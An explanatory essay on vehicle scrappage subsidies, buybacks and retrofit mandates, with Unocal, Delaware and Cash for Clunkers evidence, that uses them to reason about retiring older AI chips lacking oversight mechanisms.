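# Vehicle scrappage subsidies and retrofit mandates as evidence for retiring older AI chips

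## What are scrappage subsidies and retrofit mandates, and why compare them with old AI chips?

Scrappage subsidies and retrofit mandates are two ways for a government to change products that people already own. A scrappage subsidy pays the owner of an old vehicle to have it destroyed. A retrofit mandate requires the owner of an old vehicle to fit new equipment to it by a set date. Governments have used both for decades, usually to cut air pollution or fuel use and sometimes to help carmakers through a recession. More recently, researchers who study AI oversight have encountered a similar problem with computer chips, and a few have suggested similar remedies.

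Most product rules apply only to units that manufacturers sell after a certain date. This is easier for the agency, which can deal with a few manufacturers instead of millions of owners, but it exempts the installed base, meaning all the units already sold and still usable. If owners replace one vehicle in fifteen each year, starting with the oldest, then five years after a new exhaust standard takes effect, two thirds of the vehicles on the road still predate it.

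### The tools

A government that does not want to wait for owners to retire their old vehicles can pay them to do it. A scrappage subsidy often requires the owner to buy a newer vehicle, as Cash for Clunkers did in the US in 2009. According to *Subsidizing Replacement of Motor Vehicles* (Canis, 2020), a report for the US Congress, the buyer got $3,500 or $4,500 off a new and more efficient vehicle, and the dealer had to scrap the trade-in. A payment for giving up a unit, with no requirement to buy a replacement, is called a buyback.

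Many vehicle subsidies don't require anyone to scrap or retrofit an old vehicle. By 2020, Canis notes, California had paid more than 350,000 rebates on electric and hybrid cars, and buyers didn't have to give up an old car to qualify. A programme like that changes what people buy, but the old car may well go to another driver.

The government can also require owners to modify or stop using older units. A retrofit mandate lets owners keep an old unit in use if they add something to it. California, for example, required owners of many older diesel trucks to install a diesel particulate filter, which traps soot in the exhaust. A phase-out bans the use of older units from a set date. California's truck rule ended in a phase-out that required nearly every heavy diesel truck in the state to have an engine of model year 2010 or later by 2023.

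Taxpayers fund a scrappage subsidy, and owners can decline it if they think the payment is too low. A mandate requires owners to comply at their own expense, so the government needs a way to identify those who don't. Vehicles already have number plates and registrations that owners must renew every year, so officials have a list of the vehicles in use and can refuse to renew the registration of any that don't comply.

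### What a payment buys

The number of payments is a poor measure of what a scrappage programme achieved, because some owners would have got rid of the vehicle anyway. Payments fall into three groups. A windfall payment goes to an owner who would have removed the vehicle at the same time without it. Other payments pay for a pull-forward, where the policy makes a removal happen earlier but does not add to the total. The rest pay for an additional removal, which would not have happened in the period studied without the policy.

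Suppose a government pays $4,000 each for 100 old cars, and a researcher then follows events for two years. The figures are invented.

| What the owner would have done without the payment | Payments | Group | Extra removals after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrapped the car at the same time | 35 | Windfall payment | 0 |
| Scrapped it later, within the two years | 45 | Pull-forward | 0 |
| Kept it in use beyond the two years | 20 | Additional removal | 20 |

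The government has spent $400,000, or $4,000 for each car scrapped. But at the end only 20 cars are off the road that would otherwise still be on it, which works out to $20,000 for each of those. The 45 pull-forwards have some value, since scrapping a car eight months early spares the neighbourhood eight months of exhaust, but they do not add to the 20.

The split depends on the period a study covers. Suppose 30 of the 45 pull-forward owners would have kept their cars for more than six months. A six-month study counts those 30 cars as additional removals, for a total of 50 at $8,000 each. A twenty-year study of the same programme finds almost no additional removals, because nearly every old car would have been scrapped by then anyway. In both cases the money buys the time the cars would have stayed in use, so a cost per additional removal means little without the period over which it was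 measured.

When a subsidy requires a purchase, we can count new vehicles sold or old vehicles destroyed, and the same payment can be a windfall on one count and additional on the other. Suppose a driver already planned to buy a new car this month and trade in a ten-year-old one. The payment is a windfall when we count sales. It can still be additional when we count removals, because the dealer would have resold the old car and its next owner might have driven it for six more years. This distinction is easy to lose when the goal is both to sell cars and to clean the air, as it was in 2009.

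Receipts don't show which group a payment belongs to, so researchers have to estimate what owners would have done without the offer. They either ask owners about their plans or compare them with similar people who couldn't get the offer, and the results vary a lot. Estimates of the extra sales from Cash for Clunkers, for example, differ about fourfold. Canis attributes this to analysts' different assumptions about how many sales the programme only moved to an earlier date.

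A mandate on its own pays nobody, so it creates no windfall payments, but its effect can also be overstated. Some of the trucks missing from the road after a deadline would have been gone by then anyway, and others are still in use elsewhere. If an owner sells a banned truck to a haulier in the next state, the first state's records show a removal even though the truck is still running. This continued use of a supposedly removed unit, in another place or by another owner, is called leakage.

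### AI accelerators and their owners

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Both tasks require vast amounts of simple arithmetic, and accelerators are designed to do many of these calculations at once. Examples include Nvidia's H100, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, where each draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a running microwave oven. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, an H100 cost $34,000 on its release in 2022, roughly the price of a new car. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025.

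Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents rather than by counting chips, because a recent chip can do several times the work of an older one. Epoch AI calculates the figure by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, a coarse but fast kind of arithmetic, by the H100's rate. Google's TPUv7 scores about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is based on specifications, and how useful a chip is in practice depends on the job.

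Ownership is concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, Epoch AI calculates, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The rest belongs to a mixed group:

- smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, of which CoreWeave is the largest
- Chinese firms
- companies that buy chips for their own use
- national laboratories and other research organisations

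The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. As of early 2026, for example, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic rented the vast majority of their computing power from cloud companies.

Ownership records for AI chips are less complete outside the largest companies. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to count 20.2 million chips, of which 15.7 million trace to a named company. About 1.1 million more went to unnamed buyers in China, and about 3.4 million went to a mix of small known firms and unknown ones. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had matched only about 15% of the chips to particular facilities, though it had looked only for large sites, and a determined search would presumably find more.

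### Why anyone wants to find them

One motive is export control. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers got between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents past the restrictions through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. This smuggling has led to interest in location verification, meaning any method of confirming where a chip is, such as timed network signals or an on-site audit. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes support for the idea in both parties in Congress and in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

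The other motive is to limit what people do with the chips. Some researchers fear that the most capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or because their developers lose control of them, and they want governments to be able to see the largest projects and stop them if necessary. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why they focus on hardware. Chips are physical objects, so an authority can withhold them, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. An authority can also measure the chips' computing power, big installations are hard to hide, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

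Sastry and colleagues, who support controls on chips, warn that careless ones could harm privacy and concentrate power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues for building oversight into hardware, concedes that governments could use such controls against legitimate research or a favoured firm's competitors. The vehicle record is evidence about how to deal with older chips if chips are governed, not about whether anyone should govern them at all.

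*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points out that advanced chips without built-in oversight mechanisms, which it calls "legacy hardware", are already in circulation. It names retrofitting and gradual phase-out as possible answers but doesn't work out either one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) observes that factories keep making chips without the mechanisms, so the number of these chips grows with delay.

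The draft Chip Security Act follows the same pattern. The text published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would require location verification before a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. A chip that is already abroad and stays in place with the same owner would not trigger this requirement, just as a truck built the year before the exhaust standard took effect does not have to meet it.

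### Where chips and vehicles differ

The resemblance is close enough to make the vehicle record worth reading, and loose enough to need care. Several differences will matter later.

Cars belong mostly to households. Cash for Clunkers offered a set rebate that owners could accept or decline, and about 677,000 buyers took it. Trucks belong to both large fleets and drivers who own a single vehicle. Most AI computing power belongs to five very large companies. A regulator could contact all five far more easily than a vehicle agency could contact every owner, but a company with hundreds of thousands of chips can also bargain over the price, go to court or hold out for a better offer. And because so much of the hardware is rented out, retiring it may hurt the customers who rent it more than the companies that own it.

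Vehicles lose their value slowly. A car can stay in ordinary use for fifteen years or more, and is usually scrapped because of wear or the cost of repairs. A chip falls behind while it still works, because newer ones do more for the same money and electricity. Epoch AI estimates that computation per dollar has doubled roughly every two and a half years, so a buyer who waits five years gets about four times as much for each dollar. For leading designs, the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Companies retire these chips later than that, since they remain in wide use for other work. A shortage can also keep old chips profitable, and most big AI companies say they want more computing power than they can buy.

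Replacement also has different effects for cars and chips. A driver who scraps an old car and buys a new one normally gets a cleaner car, which is the purpose of the policy. A company that swaps an old chip for a new one gets more computing power. Replacing an untraceable chip with a traceable one helps a government that wants to know where chips are, but it may not help one that wants to limit computing.

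Much of the harm from an old diesel truck comes from soot that reaches people living near the road or port, so they breathe cleaner air once the truck is gone, even if it has only moved to another state. (Its carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever the engine runs.) Location hardly matters for computing, because a developer can rent chips on another continent and use them over a network. Epoch AI notes that Chinese companies can obtain offshore cloud computing this way. A chip that moves from one country to a data centre in another can therefore keep serving the same customer.

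## Who accepts an offer to scrap, and how much use does the payment remove?

A buyback removes only the cars whose owners would rather have the money. Economists predict which cars those are by starting from the choice owners already face every year between keeping an old car running and giving it up.

*Fleet Turnover and Old Car Scrap Policies* (Alberini, Harrington and McConnell, 1998) models an owner's choice to keep or scrap a car. The car's value in working order, V, is the benefit of driving it over the coming year, minus running costs, plus whatever it will be worth at the end of the year. The owner keeps the car as long as V is greater than R + S, where R is the bill for any repair it needs and S is the most anyone will pay her to scrap it.

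Suppose a car is worth $1,500 to its owner and a scrapyard would pay $150 for it (the figures are invented). If the gearbox fails and the repair costs $900, she will repair the car, because its value minus the repair bill is $600, which is more than the scrapyard would pay. If the government offers her $700 to scrap the car, she will accept when the gearbox has failed but not while the car is working and worth $1,500 to her. An offer of this size therefore mostly affects cars that already have something wrong with them.

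The price of a replacement also affects whether an owner scraps a car. Linn (2020), in *How Targeted Vehicle Scrappage Subsidies Can Reduce Pollution Effectively*, gives the example of a driver with a $2,000 repair bill. Scrapping makes sense if an equivalent working car costs $1,000, but the driver will probably repair the old car if a replacement costs $3,000. In the second case, a $500 subsidy lowers the net price of replacement to $2,500, which makes scrapping more likely, although repair is still cheaper.

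### Why a fixed offer draws the worst cars

Cars of the same age can differ greatly in value. If three fifteen-year-old cars are worth $400, $900 and $2,500 to their owners, an offer of $500 will attract only the first, which probably has the least life left. This is an example of adverse selection, in which a fixed offer attracts the units worth least, which were closest to retirement. The seller usually knows more than the buyer about the car's condition.

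An offer of $1,000 also gets the second car, which would have run for longer, but the first owner receives $1,000 for a car she would have given up for $400. A higher offer therefore raises the average quality of the cars scrapped but overpays for the worst ones. Whether it is better value depends on how much longer the better cars would have lasted.

Adverse selection can also apply to mileage. Linn points out that a household that expects to drive a car a lot gets more out of it and is less likely to scrap it. But the scrapped cars may pollute more per mile, since a car in poor condition can emit more than a sound one of the same age.

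### The cost of a year of use

We can compare offers by counting the unit-years of use that each one removes. A unit-year, or car-year for cars, is one unit kept out of use for a year in which it would otherwise have been running.

Suppose a programme buys N cars and spends S on the offer and A on administration for each. Its total cost is N × (S + A). Windfall payments remove no use, so let F be the share of the cars that would otherwise have stayed on the road, and L their average remaining life in years. The programme then removes N × F × L car-years. Dividing the cost by the car-years, N cancels out:

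**Cost per additional unit-year = (S + A) ÷ (F × L)**

F includes pull-forwards, even short ones: a car scrapped six months early counts as half a car-year.

This example applies the formula to a low and a high offer, using invented figures. A $500 offer with $50 of administration attracts cars of which 70% would have stayed in use, for two years on average. The cost is $550 ÷ (0.7 × 2), or $393 per car-year. A $1,000 offer with the same administration attracts better cars, of which 85% would have stayed in use, for three years on average. The cost is $1,050 ÷ (0.85 × 3), or $412 per car-year, so doubling the offer raises the cost per car-year by only about 5%. If the better cars also had only two years left, the high offer would cost $618 per car-year. Remaining life is therefore the most important input to estimate accurately, and it is also the hardest to observe.

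### Unocal's programme in Los Angeles

The oil company Unocal ran the first scrappage demonstration in the United States to show that removing old cars could clean the air more cheaply than ever stricter rules for factories and new vehicles. *Retiring Old Cars* (1992), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the program. From June 1990, Unocal paid $700 for each car built before 1971. The owner had to drive the car to the site, show that it had been registered for the past year and prove at least six months' ownership. Each owner could sell only one car. These conditions were meant to exclude cars that were already off the road and dealers who might buy up wrecks for the payment.

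Unocal had planned to scrap 7,000 cars, but money from Ford, the regional air quality agency and others raised the total to 8,376. Laboratory tests on 74 of the cars found that they emitted 16.3 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, about twice what Unocal had projected and 65 times as much as a new car. (Hydrocarbons from unburned fuel help to form smog.) The owners said they drove the cars about 5,500 miles a year, so the cars were still in regular use.

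Nearly half of the sellers in a later survey had bought a replacement, typically a 1983 or 1984 model, and 36% were driving another car that they already owned. Removing a car therefore doesn't remove all the driving, and the pollution saved is the difference between what the old car would have emitted and what its replacement emits.

The tests measured how much the cars polluted, but not how much longer they would have lasted. The Office of Technology Assessment assumed about three years. It projected that a national programme buying a million cars built before 1971, at $700 each plus $50 for administration, would cut hydrocarbon emissions by about 60,000 tons a year. Attributing the whole cost to hydrocarbons gives about $4,200 per ton, or $6,250 if the cars had only two years left. The agency worried that some programmes might attract cars that were hardly used, and it recommended treating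 any new programme as an experiment.

### The Delaware survey

A much smaller programme in Delaware in 1992 produced better evidence on remaining life. The US Generating Company, an electricity producer, estimated that it needed to scrap 125 cars to offset the pollution from carrying coal to one of its plants, and offered owners $500 per car. Economists then surveyed both the owners who accepted and a sample of those who refused, whereas Unocal's figures covered only sellers. Alberini, Edelstein and McConnell describe the results in *Will Speeding the Retirement of Old Cars Improve Air Quality?*, a 1994 article in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future.

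The company first approached the owners of 1,034 cars that had failed an emissions test even after repairs but had a waiver to stay on the road. Sixty of them sold. It then made offers to about 3,000 randomly chosen owners of cars built before 1980, and bought another 65. The survey asked owners how long they planned to keep their cars and the lowest price they would have accepted. The economists estimated from the answers that a car sold for $500 would have lasted another 1.7 years. The average for all cars of that vintage was 4.2 years, so an agency that used that average would have overstated the use removed by a factor of about 2.5.

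*Estimating an Emissions Supply Function from Accelerated Vehicle Retirement Programs* (Alberini, Harrington and McConnell, 1996) used the Delaware data to link the lowest price an owner would accept to the car's remaining life, which makes it possible to predict what other offers would have bought. The table takes participation, remaining life and cost per ton from Resources. The other columns apply the formula, using the Office of Technology Assessment's $50 for administration. F is set to 1 because the estimates of remaining life already include its effect: they are averages over all the cars sold, including any that were about to be scrapped anyway.

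| Offer | Cars sold per 1,000 eligible | Remaining life (years) | Car-years removed | Cost per car-year | Cost per ton of hydrocarbons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 43 | 1.7 | 73 | $324 | $5,946 |
| $700 | 128 | 2.1 | 269 | $357 | $6,572 |
| $1,000 | 300 | 2.5 | 750 | $420 | $7,509 |
| $1,500 | 570 | 3.1 | 1,767 | $500 | $9,123 |

The $500 offer is the cheapest per car-year but removes very little use. Doubling it to $1,000 removes ten times as much use and raises the cost per car-year by only 30%, because the extra cars are better. High offers therefore look better than the overpayment problem might suggest, but the average hides some of the cost of expansion. Going from $1,000 to $1,500 costs about $560 for each extra car-year, since the programme also has to pay $500 more to everyone who would have sold for $1,000.

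The rows for higher offers are less reliable than the first. Nobody in Delaware received $1,500, so those estimates depend on what owners said they would accept, and the economists describe the estimates at high prices as uncertain. The economists also assume a programme too small to affect used-car prices.

The programme as it ran cut hydrocarbons by about 15 tons, at around $5,000 per ton, or a little over $4,000 per ton for the cars with waivers alone. Harrington and Walls, in the same issue of the magazine, write that the US Environmental Protection Agency regarded anything below $5,000 per ton as highly cost-effective and anything below $10,000 as reasonable. Reductions from cleaner petrol cost about $3,900 per ton, and those from cars that ran on methanol about $30,000. A small buyback was therefore a reasonable way to reduce smog, though not the cheapest.

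### Assumed lifetimes and inspection records

*An Economic Analysis of Scrappage* (Hahn, 1995) simulated the costs and benefits of such programmes in Los Angeles. According to *Cash for Clunkers, Economics of*, a post on the blog Knowledge Problem, Hahn concluded that a programme aimed at high-pollution areas could produce net benefits, but that a lot depended on whether a scrapped car would have run for two more years or four. Hahn used three years, the figure in the Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines. Alberini and colleagues object that the Delaware data put remaining life well below three years for offers of up to $1,000. At the $500 offer, using 1.7 years instead of three raises the cost of each year of car use removed by about 75%.

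Alberini and colleagues also criticise the way Hahn valued the cars. He used dealers' price guides, with one price for cars in good condition and another for cars in fair condition. Since the cars that owners sell to a scrappage programme come from the bottom of the range, an average price leaves out much of the variation that determines who will accept. When they put the Delaware valuations into a simulated fleet of 1,000 California cars, they found that a scrappage programme on its own was unlikely to reduce emissions much.

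Even the Delaware estimates rely on owners' plans, and people can be wrong about how long a car will last. *Clunkers or Junkers?* (Sandler, 2012) instead uses records of each car's use from California's required regular emissions inspections. It compares cars scrapped by a long-running programme in the San Francisco Bay Area with similar ones that stayed on the road. Adverse selection was a problem throughout, and the programme became steadily less cost-effective as the vehicle fleet depreciated. A survey reported in Access Magazine's *Scrapping Old Cars* also suggests adverse selection, since sellers had driven their cars less than the California average.

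The Bay Area Air Quality Management District once offered $650 for a working, registered vehicle of model year 1987 or older, according to its archived page *Vehicle Buy Back Program*. It now pays $2,000 for vehicles of model year 2000 or older.

### How used-car prices affect scrapping

Owners decide whether to scrap a car based on what it is worth, so anything that changes used-car prices changes how many cars they scrap. This includes rules that apply only to new cars. If a stricter standard makes new cars more expensive, some buyers turn to used ones and push up their price. More repairs are then worth paying for, so old cars stay on the road longer. This is the Gruenspecht effect, which the economist Howard Gruenspecht described in 1982.

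Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, measured how strongly scrapping responds to price. Simply comparing prices with scrapping would mislead, because something like a rise in mechanics' wages can affect both. They used the price of petrol instead. When petrol gets more expensive, thirsty cars lose value compared with efficient ones, for reasons that have nothing to do with the cost of repairs. The question is then whether owners scrap more of the thirsty cars. US registration records, mainly from 1999 to 2009, show that they do. A 10% fall in a car's value raises its scrap rate by about 7%. (That is 7% of the rate, so a rate of 10% a year becomes 10.7%.)

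They used this estimate in a simple model of the US car market and found that fuel-economy standards lose 13–16% of their expected fuel savings because owners keep old cars for longer. A rule for new units can therefore prolong the use of old ones, but at least for cars, most of the expected savings remain.

The same estimate can be used to work out roughly what a standing scrappage offer buys. In the data that Jacobsen and van Benthem assembled, a fifteen-year-old vehicle is worth $2,668 on average, and owners scrap 10.3% of them each year. If a government offers $500 for any of these vehicles for a year, and the offer has the same effect as a $500 (19%) fall in value, the scrap rate rises by about 13%. Out of every 1,000 vehicles, owners scrap 116 or 117 instead of 103. If every owner who scraps a vehicle claims the money, the government pays for about 117 vehicles to get 13 or 14 additional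 removals that year, or roughly $4,300 per additional removal.

In the formula, F is only about 0.12. Even if each additional vehicle would have run for another four years (an invented figure), a car-year costs nearly $1,200 with $50 for administration. That is far above the Delaware estimate, even allowing for inflation. Timing may be part of the reason, because a single round of offers reaches few owners who were already about to scrap their cars, while an offer open all year can take in nearly all the year's ordinary retirements. The calculation also counts wrecks and cars with dead engines, which most programmes refuse to buy.

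A large buyback can also reduce its own effect. Both the Delaware economists and the Office of Technology Assessment expected that scrapping many old cars would raise the price of the rest. Suppose a buyback leaves a million old cars, of which owners would normally scrap 100,000 a year, and raises their price by 5%. By Jacobsen and van Benthem's estimate, owners would then scrap about 3,500 fewer, which must be subtracted from the number the buyback removed. People outside the area may also bring in old cars to replace the missing ones. If the offer is permanent, some owners will keep a car they would otherwise have scrapped so they can sell it to the programme later.

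### Do eligibility rules help?

Most programmes try to exclude cars that no longer run. South Coast AQMD's *Old Vehicle Scrapping* lists the checks used by the air quality agency for the Los Angeles area. They include having a headlight, a brake light and at least one side window, and starting without the owner pouring petrol into the carburettor. These checks prevent many windfall payments, because a car that no longer runs was probably going to be scrapped anyway. They do much less to exclude a car that still runs but will soon need a major repair. The Bay Area programme also inspects vehicles, but Sandler still found adverse selection there.

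Minimum age limits make sense for reducing smog, because the oldest cars were built to much weaker emissions standards. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that buying cars from before 1971 instead of before 1980 would raise the emissions benefit by 22–36%. But if the aim is to remove as much future use as possible, a minimum age selects the cars with the least use left. Age is also a crude guide to condition. In the Delaware data, the price an owner would accept depended much more on the car's odometer reading and condition than on its age.

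A programme can instead vary the payment with the use it expects to remove. Linn modelled a flat $500 payment for all vehicles more than ten years old and found that it would cost the government about $610 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided. With the same total budget, payments based on each vehicle's age and class (car or light truck) cut the cost by about a quarter by paying more for younger vehicles, whereas an age limit favours older ones. In a second model, adding the odometer reading to payments based on age, class and emissions rate cut the cost by a further 32%. Overall, targeting cut the cost roughly in half.

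The result for odometers probably overstates their usefulness. Linn assumed that all vehicles of the same model and year last for the same number of miles, so that a car with 50,000 fewer miles on its odometer than another has exactly 50,000 more left. Real cars vary, and the model also leaves out changes in how much people drive. Still, age and class explain only about half of the variation in odometer readings, so the readings give a programme a lot of extra information. Where the state inspects cars regularly, as California does, it can also check the reading against earlier ones and see whether the car has been in regular use.

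Emissions tests can also help a programme get dirtier cars for the same money. In Delaware, cars with waivers emitted about 60% more hydrocarbons from the tailpipe than the others, but Alberini and colleagues found no sign that a waiver changed the price owners would accept. Choosing cars that fail the test lowers the cost per ton but does not address their remaining life. It also gives owners a reason to tamper with a car so that it fails. The Office of Technology Assessment was not very worried about that, because even with some cheating the programme would do no worse than one that accepted every car.

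## What did Cash for Clunkers buy?

Unocal scrapped 8,376 cars in Los Angeles. In the summer of 2009, the US government's Cash for Clunkers program paid for the scrapping of about eighty times as many in less than two months, and every owner had to buy or lease a new vehicle to get the money. The program's sharp eligibility rules and sudden start and stop help economists find people to compare with those who used it, so several teams have tried to measure what the money achieved.

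### Eight weeks in 2009

The economist Alan Blinder proposed the programme in a newspaper article in 2008, when the car industry was collapsing. Between 2007 and 2009, US sales of cars and light trucks fell by 36% and production by 47%, according to Canis. President Obama signed the law on 24 June 2009. It provided $1 billion for vouchers and gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) 30 days to write the detailed rules.

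To take part, an owner first needed a vehicle that qualified, which for cars and most light trucks meant an official rating of 18 miles per gallon or less. The vehicle had to be drivable and less than 25 years old, and the same owner had to have kept it registered and insured for the past year. The largest pickups and vans have no official rating, so NHTSA accepted those of model year 2001 or earlier.

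The owner then chose a new vehicle with a list price of no more than $45,000. A new car had to get at least 22 miles per gallon. The voucher was worth $3,500 if the car beat the old vehicle by 4 to 9 miles per gallon, and $4,500 if it beat it by 10 or more. A new SUV or small pickup had to beat the old vehicle by only 2 miles per gallon for the smaller voucher and 5 for the larger.

The dealer deducted the voucher from the price at the sale and claimed the money back from the government. Scrapping the old vehicle meant destroying its engine and drivetrain, which ruled out the simplest form of leakage, reselling it as a working car.

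Because the old vehicle had to be scrapped, the voucher replaced its trade-in value. If a dealer would have paid $1,000 for the vehicle, a $4,500 voucher left its owner $3,500 better off, and the owner of a vehicle worth $4,500 gained nothing. The offer therefore attracted the least valuable vehicles, as the small buybacks had.

Dealers began submitting claims on 27 July, at about seven times the rate officials had expected. The first billion dollars lasted about a week. Congress added $2 billion in early August, and NHTSA eventually hired 7,000 short-term contractors to keep up with the paperwork. The programme closed on 24 August, although the law had allowed it to run until November. It paid out $2.85 billion for 677,842 vehicles, an average of $4,209 each. Busse, Knittel and colleagues (2012) found in *Did “Cash for Clunkers” Deliver?* that buyers received the full rebate, with dealers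 keeping none of it through higher prices.

### How many of the sales were extra?

NHTSA surveyed the buyers and estimated that about 600,000 of the sales would not have happened at the time without the voucher. Survey answers are weak evidence for this, so other economists looked for comparison groups.

Mian and Sufi (2012), in *The Effects of Fiscal Stimulus*, used 2008 registration records to count the eligible vehicles in each city, then compared new-car sales in cities with many and cities with few. The programme was national, but it could do little where few people owned an eligible vehicle. Sales rose much more in the cities with many eligible vehicles, which implied 370,000 extra sales nationally in July and August. Over the next ten months, sales in those cities were lower than in the others, which offset most of the increase.

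Cities with many old gas-guzzlers also differed from other cities in being more rural, for instance, and having higher unemployment. To check whether such differences could explain the result, Mian and Sufi's 2010 working paper repeated the calculation with every starting month from January 2004 to July 2008. None of these months produced as large a jump or as sharp a fall afterwards, so the timing strongly suggests that the programme was the cause.

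The size of the estimate is less certain. It leaves out any extra sales in the cities with the fewest eligible vehicles, because it assumes that the programme had no effect there. Yet those cities still had more than half the average number of eligible vehicles, relative to normal car sales. Green, Melzer and colleagues (2016) report in the working paper of *Accelerator or Brake?* that a simple correction would raise the estimate to 893,000. That is more than the total number of vouchers, so the correction is clearly too large, but the true figure could well be higher than 370,000.

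Li, Linn and Spiller (2013), in *Evaluating “Cash-for-Clunkers”*, compared American sales with Canadian sales. If the two would otherwise have followed similar paths, a jump in American sales relative to Canadian ones measures the programme's effect. This method also gave an estimate of about 370,000 extra sales. Its weakness is different, since anything else that pushed the two markets apart that summer would distort the result. The agreement between the two estimates is somewhat reassuring because the methods have such different weaknesses.

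*Cash for Corollas* (Hoekstra, Puller and West, 2017) compares households on either side of the eligibility cutoff, a method called a regression discontinuity design. Households whose oldest vehicle was rated at 18 miles per gallon could usually get a voucher, while those at 19 usually couldn't. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so a sudden difference at the cutoff is probably due to the programme. Using state records for about 4.5 million Texas households, the study found that eligibility raised the chance of buying a new vehicle in July and August by about half a percentage point, a relative increase of more than 50%.

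The effect was large for these households, but it implied only 276,000 extra sales nationally. The other 59% of vouchers were a windfall, at least in terms of sales, for people who would have bought a new vehicle in those two months anyway.

The programme may have had less effect near the cutoff than elsewhere. To get the $4,500 voucher, the owner of an 18-mile-per-gallon car had to buy a new car that got at least 28 miles per gallon, while the owner of a 12-mile-per-gallon car needed one that got only 22. Owners near the cutoff had fewer cars to choose from, so they may have been less likely to take part. If so, applying the Texas result to the whole country understates the extra sales.

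The published version of *Accelerator or Brake?* (Green, Melzer and colleagues, 2020) has the highest of the main academic estimates of the programme's effect, at roughly 500,000 purchases. It uses the government's Consumer Expenditure Survey, which records the vehicles each household owns, to compare eligible vehicles with similar ones whose fuel economy was slightly too high to qualify. By the end of September, owners had traded in 1.9% of the eligible vehicles for new ones, compared with about 0.5% of the ineligible ones.

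This method covers a wider range of vehicles than the Texas study, but the sample is small. Green and colleagues' working paper compares about 1,700 eligible vehicles with about 2,300 ineligible ones. Its standard error implies a 95% range from about 210,000 to about 800,000 extra purchases, which includes every other academic team's result. The gap between 276,000 and 500,000 may therefore be partly due to chance.

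### Why a voucher at the dealership drew so many buyers

Buyers finance about 80% of new vehicles, and lenders usually want a down payment. The $4,500 voucher was larger than the down payment on nearly 70% of the car purchases in the survey. A household could therefore buy a new car without putting down any of its own cash, which a tax credit that arrived the following spring would not have allowed.

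Green and colleagues tested whether help with the down payment mattered by looking at people who still owed money on the old vehicle. These owners had to repay the loan before the vehicle could be scrapped, so the voucher left them less, or nothing, for a down payment. They hardly responded to the programme. Households with other debts, such as credit card balances, took part as readily as anyone else, which suggests that debt in general was not the obstacle. The poorest third of households responded about as strongly as the rest.

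The published version of *Accelerator or Brake?* attributes low participation among owners with car loans to a preference for smaller down payments. The working paper had said that these owners lacked the cash to take part. The evidence on savings never fit that earlier explanation well, because households with less than $300 in the bank seemed to respond less than those with moderate savings, though the figures are imprecise. Under either explanation, an immediate discount attracts buyers whom a later payment of the same size would not.

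### The price of an extra sale

The cost of the programme depends on what is counted. Each row of the table divides the same $2.85 billion by a different number.

| What is counted | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Old vehicles scrapped | 678,000 | $4,200 |
| Extra sales by the end of August 2009 (Green and colleagues) | 500,000 | $5,700 |
| Extra sales by the end of August 2009 (Mian and Sufi; Li and colleagues) | 370,000 | $7,700 |
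| Extra sales by the end of August 2009 (Hoekstra and colleagues) | 276,000 | $10,300 |
| Extra sales by the end of December 2009 (Hoekstra and colleagues) | about 138,000 | about $20,700 |
| Extra sales by the end of April 2010 (Hoekstra and colleagues) | about 0 | no finite figure |

Mian and Sufi estimated 360,000 extra sales in their working paper and 370,000 in the published version. Some accounts still use the older figure, which gives a cost of about $7,900 per extra sale.

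The last two rows depend on when the extra buyers would have bought a car without the program. Hoekstra and colleagues found that they would all have bought one between September 2009 and April 2010, at a fairly even rate. About half of the 276,000 would therefore have bought by the end of December, leaving about 138,000 extra sales at that point. By the end of April no extra sales are left, so a cost per extra sale can't be calculated.

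The zero is a best estimate, and the result varied across the six ways Hoekstra and colleagues ran the calculation. These differed in how wide a range of vehicles they included and how they fitted the trend on each side of the cutoff. In one version, about a third of the extra purchases remained after ten months, which would put the cost at around $31,000 per remaining purchase. In another, eligible households had bought fewer vehicles than ineligible ones by then.

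Other teams also found a quick reversal. In a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that Canis describes, Adam Copeland and James Kahn compared eligible and ineligible models over time. They estimated that the programme pulled forward about 450,000 sales, mostly from the last quarter of 2009, and that its cumulative effect was essentially zero by January 2010. Green and colleagues' estimate reaches zero in March, but too few households were left in their survey by then to measure this well.

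### Moving demand into a recession

The programme did not increase car sales over several years, but its supporters had a more modest aim. In 2009 the President's Council of Economic Advisers described it as one of several stimulus programmes meant to shift spending from the future to the present. A sale is worth more to the economy in a deep recession, when factories are idle and workers have no jobs, than it would be a few years later. On this view, the government was paying to bring sales forward. The Center for American Progress, a think tank that defended the programme, argued that Mian and Sufi had confirmed its success in doing so.

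This is a fair reply to the claim that the programme failed because it produced no lasting extra sales, but it depends on how far forward the sales were moved. The Council expected the lost sales to be spread over five years, by which time the economy should have recovered. Most were lost within ten months. Unemployment was 9.5% in July 2009 and 9.9% in April 2010, so the programme took sales from months when the job market was no better.

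Green and colleagues suggest that the programme's speed could be one reason for the quick reversal. When money runs out within weeks, the people most likely to get it are those who were already preparing to buy. If that is what happened, a slower programme might have brought forward sales from further in the future. Nobody has tested this on Cash for Clunkers itself.

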